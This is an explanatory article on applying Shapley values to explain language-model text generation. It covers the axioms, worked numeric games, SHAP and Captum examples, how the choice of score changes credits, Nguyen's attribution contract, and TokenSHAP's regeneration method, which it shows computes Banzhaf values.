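# Shapley value attribution for text generated by language models

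## The Shapley value and text generated token by token

Shapley value attribution divides credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. The rule for dividing it comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players share what they earn together. For a language model, the players are parts of the prompt, such as words, sentences or documents, and the earnings are some measure of the model's answer. A part gets positive credit if it tends to raise the measure and negative credit if it tends to lower it.

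People who rely on a model's answer often want to know which part of the prompt produced it. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) consider decision support, where a person acts on the model's recommendation. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asks whether a model that stands in for a shopper is reacting to the products or to the wording of the question. In both settings, the effect of one part of the prompt depends on the other parts. A question and the document it refers to may each be useless without the other, so testing one part alone doesn't measure its contribution.

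### How a language model writes

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In Christoph Molnar's essay *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. Given those eight tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. In Molnar's example, the most likely next token is "No", at about 36%.

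To write a longer text the model repeats this step. It appends the chosen token to the text so far and computes a new set of probabilities for the token after that. A model that works this way is autoregressive. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

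Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before $y_t$. Each factor depends on both the prompt and the tokens already generated, so the prompt influences later tokens partly through earlier ones.

Products of many probabilities become tiny, so researchers usually work with the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token or text. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.2, and its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.609. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. Adding a token can't raise the sum, so long answers tend to have low log-probabilities even when every word is unsurprising.

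A decoding method chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same text. Random decoding, the usual practice, draws each token from the distribution, so "No" would open the answer in about 36 of 100 runs. Naudot and colleagues describe two settings that affect the draw. Temperature rescales the distribution, and low temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$.

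Although the text varies from run to run, it is drawn from the same distribution each time. Mohammadi points out that the probability of a given answer is a fixed function of the exact prompt.

### Shapley's rule

Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to measure what taking part in a game is worth to each player. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a firm whose profit depends on which employees choose to work together. A coalition is a set of players who are present while all others are absent. The value function $v$ assigns one number to each coalition, which in this example is the profit. The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

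A single marginal contribution is a poor measure of a player, because it depends on who is already in the room. Shapley's solution was to average. The version that is easiest to picture comes from Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. Line up the $n$ players in a random order, let them join one at a time, and record how much the value changes when player $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders:

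$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same players ahead of $i$, and collecting them gives the subset form, in which $N$ is the set of all players and $\Delta_i(S)$ is short for the marginal contribution of player $i$ to $S$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \, \Delta_i(S)$$

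The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and everyone else can arrive after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains.

Why this average and not some other? The usual defence is a set of four axioms. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, list them in a review of Shapley methods for language:

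- Efficiency: all players' credits add up to the value of the full input minus that of the reference, which is the input the model sees when every player is absent.
- Symmetry: two players that contribute equally to every coalition get equal credit.
- Null player (or dummy): a player that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each player's credit is the sum of its credits under those two.

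The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley's paper had three, which lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) call symmetry, linearity and carrier. The carrier axiom covers both efficiency and the null player, because it divides the whole value among the players who matter and gives the rest nothing. Shapley also set the value of the empty coalition to zero, and Mosca and colleagues keep that convention. It suits firms better than language models, because an empty string is still a valid prompt, as Naudot and colleagues note, and the model will respond to it. The efficiency axiom above therefore subtracts the value of the reference, $v(\emptyset)$.

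Analysts were already applying the Shapley value to regression models by 2001. It became popular in machine learning mainly through Lundberg and Lee (2017), who named their version SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* shows that six existing explanation methods all express a prediction as a base value plus one effect per input feature. Among explanations of that form, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. Local accuracy, which corresponds to the efficiency axiom, requires the base value and effects to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to have no effect. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's credit does not fall. The proof builds on a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton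 Young, so it derives Shapley's formula from somewhat different conditions than the four axioms.

### One game and four sets of numbers

Suppose a prompt has three parts. A is a question, B is a passage that contains the answer, and C is an instruction about the form of the answer. A score measures the quality of the model's output. It is 6 when only A and B are present, 12 when all three parts are present, and 0 for every other coalition, including the empty one. The three parts can join in six orders, and each row below shows how much each part adds to the score when it joins in that order.

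| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 2, which add up to 12. The subset form gives the same result. For three players its weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two, so A receives 6 × 1/6 for joining B and 12 × 1/3 for joining B and C.

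These numbers also follow from the axioms without any averaging. The game is the sum of two simpler games, one that pays 6 whenever A and B are both present and one that pays 6 only when all three players are. In the first, C is a null player and gets nothing, while A and B are symmetric and get 3 each. In the second, all three are symmetric and get 2 each. Additivity then gives 5, 5 and 2. Every game can be split into games like these, some with negative payments, so the axioms allow only one answer.

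The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a 1960s index of voting power, averages the same marginal contributions with different weights. It treats every coalition of the other players equally:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

A can join four coalitions: the empty one, B alone, C alone, and B with C. Its contributions are 0, 6, 0 and 12, which average 4.5. B also gets 4.5. C adds 6 to the coalition of A and B and nothing to the other three, so it gets 1.5. The total is 10.5, which is less than 12. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, attributes this failure of efficiency to the fixed weights.

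The leave-one-out effect is the value lost when one player is removed from the complete input, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Removing A or B reduces the score from 12 to 0, so each has an effect of 12, while removing C reduces it by 6. Adding one player to the empty prompt, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, gives an effect of 0 for all three.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
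| Banzhaf value | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 12 | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| Effect alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is correct for a different purpose. Someone who has to split the 12 points among the parts, with nothing left over, needs the Shapley values. The Banzhaf value measures how much a part changes the score on average when a coin flip decides whether each other part is included. The leave-one-out effect is useful to an editor who is about to cut one part from the finished prompt, and the last row shows what a single part would achieve by itself if added to an empty prompt.

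The leave-one-out effects sum to far more than 12 because A and B each get full credit for a result that needs both. When parts duplicate each other, leave-one-out gives them too little credit instead. Shapley analysed a market in which a pair of gloves is worth one dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the Shapley value of the left glove is 2/3 and that of each right glove is 1/6. The leave-one-out effect of each right glove is zero, since the other can take its place. The same can happen with a fact that appears twice in a prompt, if the answer changes only when both copies are deleted.

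### From a classifier to a text generator

A classifier returns a score for every class in a fixed list, whatever the input, so the value function is easy to choose. To explain why a model labelled a review "positive", $v(S)$ can be the score of "positive" when only the words in the coalition $S$ are present. Covert and colleagues found that many explanation methods use the class score this way, sometimes after a simple transformation such as the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the class's probability to the probability of everything else. The same class has a score under every coalition, although someone still has to decide how to represent absent words in the model's input.

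A language model that predicts one token fits this setup, with the tokens in its vocabulary as the classes. Molnar's essay explains the log-probability of "No". A longer answer requires a prediction for each token, so six output tokens and eight input tokens give 48 separate credits, a table instead of a list. When the answer is fixed and the score is log-probability, additivity can reduce the table to one credit per input token. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an input token's six credits add up to its credit for the whole answer.

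That works only because the answer is fixed. If the model writes freely, each coalition may lead to a different text, and with a vocabulary of 200,000 there are about 6 × 10³¹ possible texts of six tokens. The model provides no single scale for measuring how far apart two of them are. Naudot and colleagues point out that a language model comes without a value function, so the analyst has to turn its text into a number. That number could be a sentiment score for each output, or its similarity to the answer the full prompt produced. The two broad approaches are fixed-answer scoring and regeneration. Fixed-answer scoring, also called teacher forcing, measures how probable the original answer remains when the input is altered. Regeneration lets the model write a new answer for each altered input and compares it with the original. With random decoding, regeneration can give two different numbers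 for the same coalition.

The uniqueness theorem applies only once a game has been defined, so it doesn't help in choosing one. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that researchers had built several different games from the same kind of model, each with its own Shapley values. Covert and colleagues sort explanation methods by three decisions: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Using Shapley values settles the last decision, but four choices remain for generated text.

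1. The players. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) allows characters, tokens or even neurons inside the model, and a prompt also divides naturally into words, sentences and documents. Grouping changes the result. If the question and the passage in the example above become a single player, their joint Shapley value falls from 10 to 9 and the instruction's rises from 2 to 3, although the model and its scores are the same. (The Banzhaf value of the merged pair stays at 9.)
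2. The replacement for absent players, which may be nothing at all, a placeholder or some other text. This choice also fixes the reference.
3. The value function, meaning the rule that assigns one number to the model's behaviour under each coalition.
4. The estimator. An exact calculation needs the value of all $2^n$ coalitions, which is 256 for eight tokens but about 10¹⁵ for fifty words, so for most prompts researchers evaluate a sample of coalitions and accept some sampling error.

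## Explaining a fixed answer: the SHAP library and the choice of score

Fixed-answer scoring gives every coalition a comparable score, the probability of the same stored answer, but it does not show what the model would have written instead.

### Scoring "They love their vodka!"

The SHAP library is open-source software that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. One of its worked examples, *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, aims to find which nationality, placed at the end of "I know many people who are", makes a language model most likely to continue with "They love their vodka!" The calculation for "Russian" goes as follows.

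1. Store the answer. The model doesn't write it here. The analyst types in "They love their vodka!", which splits into five tokens.
2. Mask parts of the prompt. The players are the seven words of the sentence and its full stop. For each coalition the library hides the absent players. In a related example, SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, an ellipsis takes the place of hidden words, and a run of hidden words shrinks to a single ellipsis.
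3. Re-score the stored answer. The model reads the masked prompt and gives a probability for "They". It then reads the masked prompt plus "They" and gives a probability for "love", and so on to the exclamation mark. Even where the model prefers another token, the stored one goes in.
4. Calculate the players' credits for each of the five tokens separately.

The result is a table of input parts by output tokens. The last column, which sums each row, is not in SHAP's example.

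| | They | love | their | vodka | ! | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.377 | 0.126 | −0.069 | 0.036 | −0.449 | −0.733 |
| know | −0.158 | 0.448 | 0.088 | −0.013 | −0.182 | 0.183 |
| many | −0.157 | 0.248 | 0.297 | −0.132 | −0.125 | 0.131 |
| people | 0.124 | 0.450 | 0.144 | 0.021 | −0.309 | 0.430 |
| who | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.175 | −0.062 | −0.122 | 0.058 |
| are | 0.109 | 0.061 | 0.253 | −0.164 | −0.071 | 0.188 |
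| Russian | −0.488 | −0.089 | −0.024 | 2.648 | 0.183 | 2.230 |
| . | 0.375 | −0.082 | −0.087 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.458 |
| Everything masked | −8.248 | −5.970 | −3.667 | −9.297 | −4.049 | −31.231 |
| Full prompt | −8.785 | −4.774 | −2.889 | −6.915 | −4.922 | −28.286 |

The credits in the "vodka" column satisfy efficiency. They add up to 2.384, which matches, apart from rounding, the rise in the score of "vodka" from −9.297 to −6.915. "Russian" alone gets 2.648, more than the whole rise, and the credits of the other parts add up to −0.264.

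The scores are log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability and the probability of all other tokens combined. The probability of "vodka" rises from about 0.009% to 0.099%, an elevenfold increase that still leaves the word very unlikely. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the whole sentence a probability of about 5 in 10 trillion, so the table explains a text that this model would almost never write. That doesn't matter for a study of the model's associations, but it would be a problem if somebody presented the table as an explanation of the model's own output.

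Comparing nationalities also needs care. The fully masked prompt is identical for all of them, so they share the same starting scores. With "American" in the sentence, "vodka" scores −11.330, which is 4.41 lower than with "Russian". But "American" gets a credit of −0.519 and "Russian" gets 2.648, a difference of only 3.17. The remaining 1.25 comes from differences in the credits of words that both prompts contain. For example, "are" gets −0.164 next to "Russian" and −0.514 next to "American". Shapley's rule divides joint effects among the words that produce them, so the difference between the swapped words' credits understates the effect of the swap. Subtracting one full-prompt score from the other gives the whole effect.

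The library sometimes calculates a variant of Shapley values. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, an example on summarising articles, uses the partition explainer. According to SHAP's documentation, this explainer arranges the players in a hierarchy of groups and returns Owen values, which average only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another. In the earlier game with a question, a passage and an instruction, pairing the question with the passage changes the credits from 5, 5 and 2 to 4.5, 4.5 and 3, and the total remains 12.

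Step 3 requires a model that returns probabilities. Some closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude, don't, as Molnar noted in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. When a model returns only text, SHAP can have it write a new text for each masked prompt, and a second model reads that text and scores the stored answer. This combines regeneration with fixed-answer scoring, and the credits reflect both models.

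### Captum's version

Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, has a similar interface. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it on a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. The prompt stops just before his interests, and the stored answer is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The players are five details of the prompt. When a detail is absent, an alternative replaces it, such as another city or occupation. Miglani and colleagues estimate the Shapley values by sampling orders of the players. The last column is again an addition.

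| | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 | −0.250 |
| Palm Coast | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 | −0.065 |
| FL | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 | −0.106 |
| lawyer | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 | 0.595 |
| His | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 | −0.101 |

These credits are in units of log-probability, so 1.081 means that "Palm Coast" multiplies the probability of golf by about three on average. Miglani and colleagues point out that the male name and pronoun raise the probability of golf and lower that of cooking, which may reflect a bias the model has learned.

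If the user supplies no answer, Captum has the model generate one, by default with greedy decoding and at most 25 tokens, and then holds it fixed. Since the answer is known before scoring starts, a single pass over the prompt and answer can score every token. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes this as a faster alternative to scoring one token at a time, though the numbers differ slightly. The user can set the score to log-probability, the default, or probability.

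The rows can also be larger units. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes a Shapley value for each document that a search system put into the prompt, separately for each token of the answer.

### From a table to one credit per part

Most readers want a single number for each part of the prompt. With log-probability as the score, they can simply add up each row. Write $x_S$ for the prompt with only the players in $S$ present, and let $v_t(S) = \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_{<t})$ be the score of the $t$-th answer token. The score of the whole answer is

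$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(S).$$

Additivity then gives

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_i(v_t).$$

This works only because the earlier answer tokens stay the same under every coalition. Otherwise the third token might be "their" under one coalition and "drink" under another, and the third column would combine scores for different tokens.

The result also does not carry over to the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. Suppose the answer has two tokens and the prompt has two parts, A and B. A affects only the first token, raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.01. B affects only the second, raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.9. The probability of the answer is then 0.0004 with neither part, 0.004 with A, 0.0009 with B and 0.009 with both.

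| Score | Credit of A | Credit of B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 2.303 | 0.811 | 74% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.00585 | 0.00275 | 68% |
| Sum of log odds | 2.312 | 2.603 | 47% |
| Sum of token probabilities | 0.009 | 0.5 | 2% |

A gets 74% of the credit under the first score, while B gets 98% under the last. The model, the prompt, the answer and Shapley's rule are the same in all four rows.

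Log-probability compares the factors by which A and B multiply the answer's probability, which are 10 and 2.25. The sum of token probabilities is the expected number of positions where the model would draw the stored token if someone corrected each wrong token before the next draw. B adds half a token to that number and A adds almost nothing. Log odds rise much faster than log-probability as a token nears certainty. For example, moving a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to its log odds but only 0.095 to its log-probability. SHAP's scores and Captum's default are therefore close for improbable tokens and far apart for tokens with probability near 1.

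In the second row, the full input's value exceeds the reference's by 0.0086, but the credits from separate tables of token probabilities add up to 0.509. Multiplying token probabilities also creates an interaction between A and B that log-probability doesn't have. B adds 0.0005 to the answer's probability when A is absent and 0.005 when A is present, but it adds 0.811 to the log-probability either way. Someone who selects probability in Captum gets a credit for the whole answer and credits for its tokens, and the token credits generally don't add up to the credit for the whole answer.

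Even a correct total can hide effects that offset each other. In Dave's case, "Palm Coast" has the largest effect in the table, on golf, but its row sums to −0.065 because it makes hiking and cooking less likely. Judged by the totals, "lawyer" is the only detail that favours the three interests taken together, which is true but would mislead a reader who wanted to know which detail led to golf.

Averages need similar attention. Dividing a row total by the number of answer tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable and leaves each part's share unchanged. Averaging over the tokens of the input does change the shares. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), by Walker and Ewetz, converts a token-by-token table into sentence scores by averaging each block of the table. With such an average, a ten-token sentence with a total credit of 2 scores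 0.2, while a two-token sentence with a total of 1 scores 0.5. Under a sum the longer sentence would come first. (The method isn't a Shapley method, but anyone grouping Shapley credits faces the same decision.)

*RepoShapley* (2026) compares log-probability with other scores for code completion, treating retrieved chunks of code as the players. One value function was the average gain in log-probability per token of the target completion, relative to having no chunks. Others used task measures such as exact match. The researchers calculated exact Shapley values under each value function, used them to select chunks, and trained a completion system on the selections. Log-probability produced the best system. The researchers' explanation is that a chunk may make the target more likely, for example by supplying the right variable type, without turning a wrong completion into a right one, in which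 case it gets no credit under exact match. The comparison supports log-probability as a training signal but is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since a useful selection of chunks needn't match what drives the model's behaviour.

### The Attribution Contract

With so many choices behind a single credit, a credit means little until someone states what it is a credit for. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes writing the question down in five elements:

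- the model score, such as a logit, probability or log-probability;
- what the analyst holds fixed;
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer;
- the generative process, such as writing from left to right;
- the features eligible to receive credit.

For models that write from left to right, Nguyen distinguishes three common contracts.

| Contract | Score | Held fixed | Eligible for credit |
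|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | nothing | prompt and earlier answer tokens |
| Prompt-conditioned | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | earlier answer tokens | prompt |
| Span-level | $\log p(y \mid x)$ | the answer | prompt |

Each column of the vodka table follows the prompt-conditioned contract, except that it uses log odds. The row totals of a log-probability table follow the span-level contract. Nguyen places Captum under the local next-token contract, but that contract doesn't fit Captum's Shapley methods, which mask only parts of the prompt.

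Nguyen measured how much these elements matter by changing one at a time on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. The prompts were 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset, and the model answered each using greedy decoding, in at most 16 tokens.

All the measurements use Integrated Gradients rather than Shapley sampling, so the results apply to Shapley sampling only by analogy. Integrated Gradients moves the input gradually from a blank reference to the real prompt and adds up how sensitive the score is to each token along the way. Like Shapley values, its credits should sum to the difference in score between the reference and the prompt, a property called completeness.

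Nguyen compared rankings of the prompt tokens by the share of their top five tokens they had in common and by their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Change | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit to log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit to probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability to probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Earlier answer tokens no longer eligible | 0.63 | 0.56 |

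A logit is the raw number a model gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. It doesn't depend on the competing tokens, while log-probability falls when a competitor gets stronger, so some disagreement between the two is unsurprising. The disagreement between probability and log-probability is more surprising, because one is the logarithm of the other. At any point on the path from the blank reference to the prompt, they rank the prompt's tokens identically. The rankings diverge when the method sums over the path, because probability gives more weight to the parts where the answer is already likely.

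Switching between log-probability and probability can reorder Shapley values in the same way, as a small example shows. The example has one answer token and three prompt parts, A, B and C. The token's probability is 0.01 with A alone, 0.001 with B alone, 0.4 with A and C, and 0.6 with B and C. With three players, the difference between A's and B's Shapley values is the average of two gaps, one without C and one with it. A ranks higher in log-probability, where the gaps are 2.30 in A's favour and 0.41 in B's, but B ranks higher in probability, where they are 0.009 in A's favour and 0.2 in B's. We can't tell from Nguyen's correlations how often real prompts behave like this under Shapley sampling.

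### The self-attribution fallacy

Under the local next-token contract, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, measured by the absolute value of the credits. The question received 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the text, even though that marker has no content.

A reader could easily conclude that the question mattered less than what the model had already written. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, the mistake of treating credit for the model's own tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't there. In an attribution map for the invented word, most of the credit goes to the words just before it and little to the document. Those words did help predict the invented word, but the document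 also influenced it by helping to produce them. To find the passage that led to the error, the analyst has to hold the earlier words fixed and assign credit only to parts of the document.

Holding the generated words fixed is different from deleting their credits afterwards. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) deletes the credits, using a method that passes credit backwards through the network and is also not a Shapley method. It averages the attributions of the chosen tokens' logits over all generation steps and discards any credit that went to generated text. If 29% of the credit is discarded, the rest no longer accounts for the whole score. Nguyen's correlation of 0.63 comes from holding the earlier tokens fixed throughout, and it shows that the ranking among the prompt tokens changes as well.

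Scores under the prompt-conditioned contract can also mislead. Suppose the answer is "The capital is Paris, so write to Paris." Once the first "Paris" is in place, the second is easy to predict, whatever the prompt contains. The word "France" in the prompt may therefore get almost no credit in the column for the second "Paris", although the model would have named another city without it. Its influence appears in the column for the first "Paris" and is included in the row total, so it is worth checking the totals before drawing conclusions from one late token. Long reasoning text before an answer can similarly reduce the credit the prompt gets in the answer's columns.

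### Credits that add up can still mislead

Nguyen found that completeness, meaning that the credits add up to the change in the score, only weakly predicted faithfulness. The tests of faithfulness removed or restored tokens in order of their credit and recorded the change in the score. The rankings beat random orders for 91% of answer tokens under removal and 78% under restoration. Beating a random order is a weak test, but most of the rankings passed it even though the credits often failed to add up. Across answer tokens, the size of the shortfall had a rank correlation of only −0.26 with success under removal and −0.22 under restoration.

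The shortfall came largely from the router. On 60 of the questions, the median gap between the credits and the actual change in the score was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choice of subnetworks to the one it made for the real prompt, the gap fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. On Steerling-8B, which fills in masked text instead of generating it from left to right, the gap generally shrank with more steps and reached 13% at 2,048 steps in one variant. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to the generative process alone.

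Shapley sampling doesn't have this problem. In any single joining order, the marginal contributions add up to exactly $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, because each step starts where the last one ended. Even an estimate from one random order therefore satisfies efficiency, however noisy its individual credits are, so efficiency can't be used to distinguish good attributions from bad ones among Shapley estimates of this kind.

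*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Suppose a user must decide between two rival hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one feature, using only the credits. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, no decision rule has a better guarantee than random guessing.

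When a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's credit to equal the model's output at the actual input minus its average output on the reference inputs. A model builder can therefore give the feature any credit by changing the model's output on reference inputs far from the actual input, while keeping its behaviour near the actual input the same. The feature can also receive the same credit in two models that behave in opposite ways near the actual input.

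Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular and three image datasets to test how well attribution methods predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in nearly every case. Simpler local methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

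It is unclear how far the theorem applies to text attribution. The proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues write that it extends to discrete features with more than a few distinct values. A prompt part has only two values, present or absent, so this extension doesn't clearly cover it. The theorem also concerns small changes around one input and model classes flexible enough to include the cases the proof relies on. It doesn't apply to linear models, and none of the experiments used language models. Nguyen adds that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE because the method isn't complete there, though this doesn't make the method reliable.

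The practical warning does apply to prompts. Suppose a stored answer has a log-probability of −10 when the prompt is empty, −5 with a passage, −12 with only the instruction to use the passage, and −3 with both. The instruction lowers the score by 2 on its own and raises it by 2 when the passage is present, so its Shapley value is zero, even though deleting it from the full prompt would lower the score by 2. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of misreading in research on clinical trials, where researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect.

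They recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. For continuous features this can take many model evaluations. In one of their examples, checking ten features with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000. Prompts can require far fewer. To test whether the finished prompt needs that instruction to keep the stored answer likely, it is enough to re-score the answer under two coalitions, the full prompt and the prompt without the instruction.

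## TokenSHAP: comparing regenerated answers

Regenerating the answer without part of the prompt shows what the model would have written in that case, which scoring a fixed answer does not. It also works without the token probabilities that fixed-answer scoring requires, because it uses only the text the model returns. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses regeneration to score the parts of a prompt in six steps.

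1. Split the prompt into players, which can be tokens or longer strings, and have the model answer the full prompt.
2. Delete each player in turn and join up what remains, which gives $n$ shortened prompts. Add a random selection of other coalitions. A setting called the sampling ratio controls how many.
3. Have the model write a new answer to every shortened prompt.
4. Compare each new answer with the original and record their similarity, a number from 0 to 1.
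5. For each player, take the average similarity over the prompts that contain it and subtract the average over the prompts that don't.
6. Normalise the results, so that users can compare different prompts and models.

A coalition's value is therefore the similarity between its answer and the original answer. The full prompt always has a value of 1, whether the original answer was right or wrong, and a misleading sentence that caused an error receives high credit. With random decoding, which Naudot and colleagues call typical, some of the measured change is due to chance.

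### What word overlap misses

TokenSHAP measures similarity with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. In the textbook version, word $t$ in text $d$ gets the weight

$$w(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d) \times \log\frac{D}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $D$ is the number of texts in some collection, and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number of those texts that contain the word. Words that occur everywhere, such as "the", get little weight. The cosine similarity of two texts with weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ is

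$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

This is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, in any order, and 0 if they have no word in common.

Suppose a prompt asks why a drug is not safe for children, and the model answers "The drug is not safe for children." Without the word "not" in the prompt, it answers "The drug is safe for children." The two answers share six words, and with plain word counts their cosine similarity is 0.93. Deleting "not" reversed the answer but lowered the similarity by only 0.07. Deleting another word might lead the model to write "Kids should avoid this medicine", which preserves the meaning but has a similarity of 0. That word would then get far more credit than "not". Document weights change these figures somewhat, but the measure still doesn't account for meaning.

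A second problem is that Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't specify which collection of texts supplies the document frequencies for the word weights. If it consists of the regenerated answers, every additional answer changes the weights. The value of a coalition then depends on which other coalitions are in the sample, so the game is no longer fixed.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the tools that an AI agent can call, such as a calculator or a stock-price service, as the players. It replaces TF-IDF with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Paraphrases therefore get high similarity, as they should, but a sentence and its negation can also get similar embeddings. MExGen, a method for explaining summaries and long answers, offers other ways to score a text.

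### A difference of means gives the Banzhaf value

A token's Shapley value is a weighted average of its marginal contributions across all possible combinations of tokens. Horovicz and Goldshmidt describe it simply as the average, and step 5 uses no weights. If the sample includes every combination, step 5 gives the Banzhaf value instead.

The proof takes a few lines. Of the $2^n$ coalitions, $2^{n-1}$ contain player $i$ and $2^{n-1}$ don't. Taking $i$ out of each coalition in the first group produces each coalition in the second group exactly once. Both averages therefore run over the same sets $S$, first with $i$ added and then without:

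$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} v(S \cup \{i\}) \;-\; \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} v(S) \;=\; \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right] = \beta_i$$

The Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide when there are two players, and also when each player adds a fixed amount to every coalition. Otherwise they can differ widely, especially for long prompts. With ten players, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/10 to the effect of adding a player to the otherwise complete prompt, while the Banzhaf value gives it 1/512. About half of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions with four or five of the other nine players. If the players are words, those coalitions are mostly sentence fragments.

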